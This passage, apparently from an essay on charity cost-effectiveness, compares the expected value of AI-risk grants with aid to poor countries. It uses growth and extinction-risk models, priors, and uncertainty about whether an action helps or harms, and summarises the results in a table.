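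The example depends on B's side effects having a positive sum. If its last score were −7.9 instead of −1, B's total would be 0.1 and the ratio would rise to 10,300. If it were −9, B would do harm overall.

*Why Charities Might Differ in Effectiveness by Many Orders of Magnitude* (2014) replied that indirect effects may multiply direct ones. For example, twice as many bed nets should lead to twice as many extra years of schooling. If two charities have the same expected multiplier and their direct effects differ 1,000-fold, so do their total effects. Tomasik answered in the comments that some side effects, such as training staff and attracting donors, don't differ 1,000-fold between health charities. Neither example settles how aid compares with AI work, which depends on how much a saved life changes the long-run future.

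### What a saved life does to the future

The 2013 reply tried to estimate aid's effect on the far future. It assumed that this effect comes from speeding up economic growth, which would let humanity settle space sooner. A model by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg implies that each year of delay puts about one galaxy permanently out of reach, of the 6.3 billion that people could reach by travelling at close to the speed of light. A year's delay is therefore as bad as a 1 in 6.3 billion chance of extinction.

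The reply then supposed that the 100 million people of a poor country together bring space settlement forward by one month, or about 26 milliseconds each. Saving one life is then worth as much to the long-run future as lowering the chance of extinction by 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁹. If saving a life costs $1,000, $1 billion of aid is worth as much as lowering that chance by about 1.3 × 10⁻¹³. Greaves and MacAskill assumed that $1 billion of AI grants lowers it by 10⁻⁵, a reduction 76 million times as large.

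The reply also includes an estimate of what the 26 milliseconds would be worth to people alive today if settling space came with technology that ended all deaths. At 1.8 deaths per second, the speed-up would save about a twentieth of a life. (The reply gives a fortieth because its calculation leaves out the 1.8.) On either way of counting, faster growth does little to close the gap.

Aid might have a much larger effect if it changes the risk of extinction. A 10 per cent risk divided equally among 8 billion people comes to about 10⁻¹¹ per person. If saving a life lowered the risk by a hundredth of that, or 10⁻¹³, the AI grants would be only about 100 times as good as aid at reducing it. Nobody knows whether the effect is that large, or even whether it raises or lowers the risk. The 2013 reply noted that growth could bring dangerous technologies faster than society can handle them, or make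 the world more stable. It argued that it would be a major coincidence if saving lives in poor countries were the best way to make humanity safer.

GiveWell's *Flow-through effects* (2013) argues that economic development and human empowerment are likely to be substantially net positive, partly because quality of life has improved in nearly every measurable way since the Industrial Revolution. GiveWell also acknowledges that it has done less empirical research on this than it would like. By contrast, Dickens argues in *Are GiveWell Top Charities Too Speculative?* (2015) that indirect effects could make GiveWell's top charities much better than they look or make them harmful, so strong evidence that bed nets prevent malaria isn't strong evidence that they do good overall.

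Suppose the donor uses Karnofsky's relative prior, and her prior for the ratio between AI work and aid is log-normal, with a median of 1 and a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. A ratio of 76 million or more then has a prior probability of about 1 in 600 trillion. Unless she has very strong evidence for the AI estimate, she has to conclude either that that estimate is far too high or that aid changes the risk of extinction by much more than the 26-millisecond figure implies.

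### Which AI estimates change

The next table shows the expected lives saved by $1,000 of AI grants divided by those saved by $1,000 of aid. It uses Greaves and MacAskill's assumption for the grants and assumes that aid saves one life per $1,000.

| Lives at stake | Aid has no long-run effect | Each life saved speeds up growth by 26 milliseconds | Each life saved lowers the risk of extinction by 10⁻¹³ |
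|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, people alive today | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 10¹⁶, Bostrom's conservative figure | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100 |
| 10⁵², Bostrom's largest figure | 10⁴¹ | 76 million | 100 |

(The first row counts only lives saved from death or extinction, so it leaves out the twentieth of a life from faster technology.)

The long-run effects of aid make a negligible difference if only present people count. Lowering the risk of extinction by 10⁻¹³ saves less than a thousandth of a present life, while the aid saves one life directly. The comparisons of Salamon's and Jones's estimates with GiveWell's charities therefore still hold.

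Estimates that rely on astronomical stakes shrink much more. If aid has any effect on the long-run future, the ratio of AI work's value to aid's stops growing once the future is large enough, because the size of the future multiplies both values. Someone who claims that AI work is 10⁴¹ times better than aid needs evidence that saving a life has almost exactly zero effect on the chance of a good future. If saving a life instead raises the risk of extinction by 10⁻¹³, aid does harm in the last two rows and a ratio is no use to the donor.

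Every estimate in the table could be wrong about whether the action helps or harms. If AI grants have a 55 per cent chance of lowering the risk and a 45 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount, Greaves and MacAskill's $12,500 per life becomes $125,000, and Salamon's 12 cents becomes $1.20. On Salamon's figure, the grants would still look far better than aid, but only if the 55 per cent is right. The discount should be heaviest for projects such as a campaign for a pause, where people who agree about the danger disagree about whether the project would reduce it, and lighter for those with fewer ways to make things worse.

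When a donor compares two AI projects that work only by changing the risk of extinction, the size of the future cancels out. She can compare how much each lowers the risk per dollar, but she still has to judge whether each one lowers it at all.
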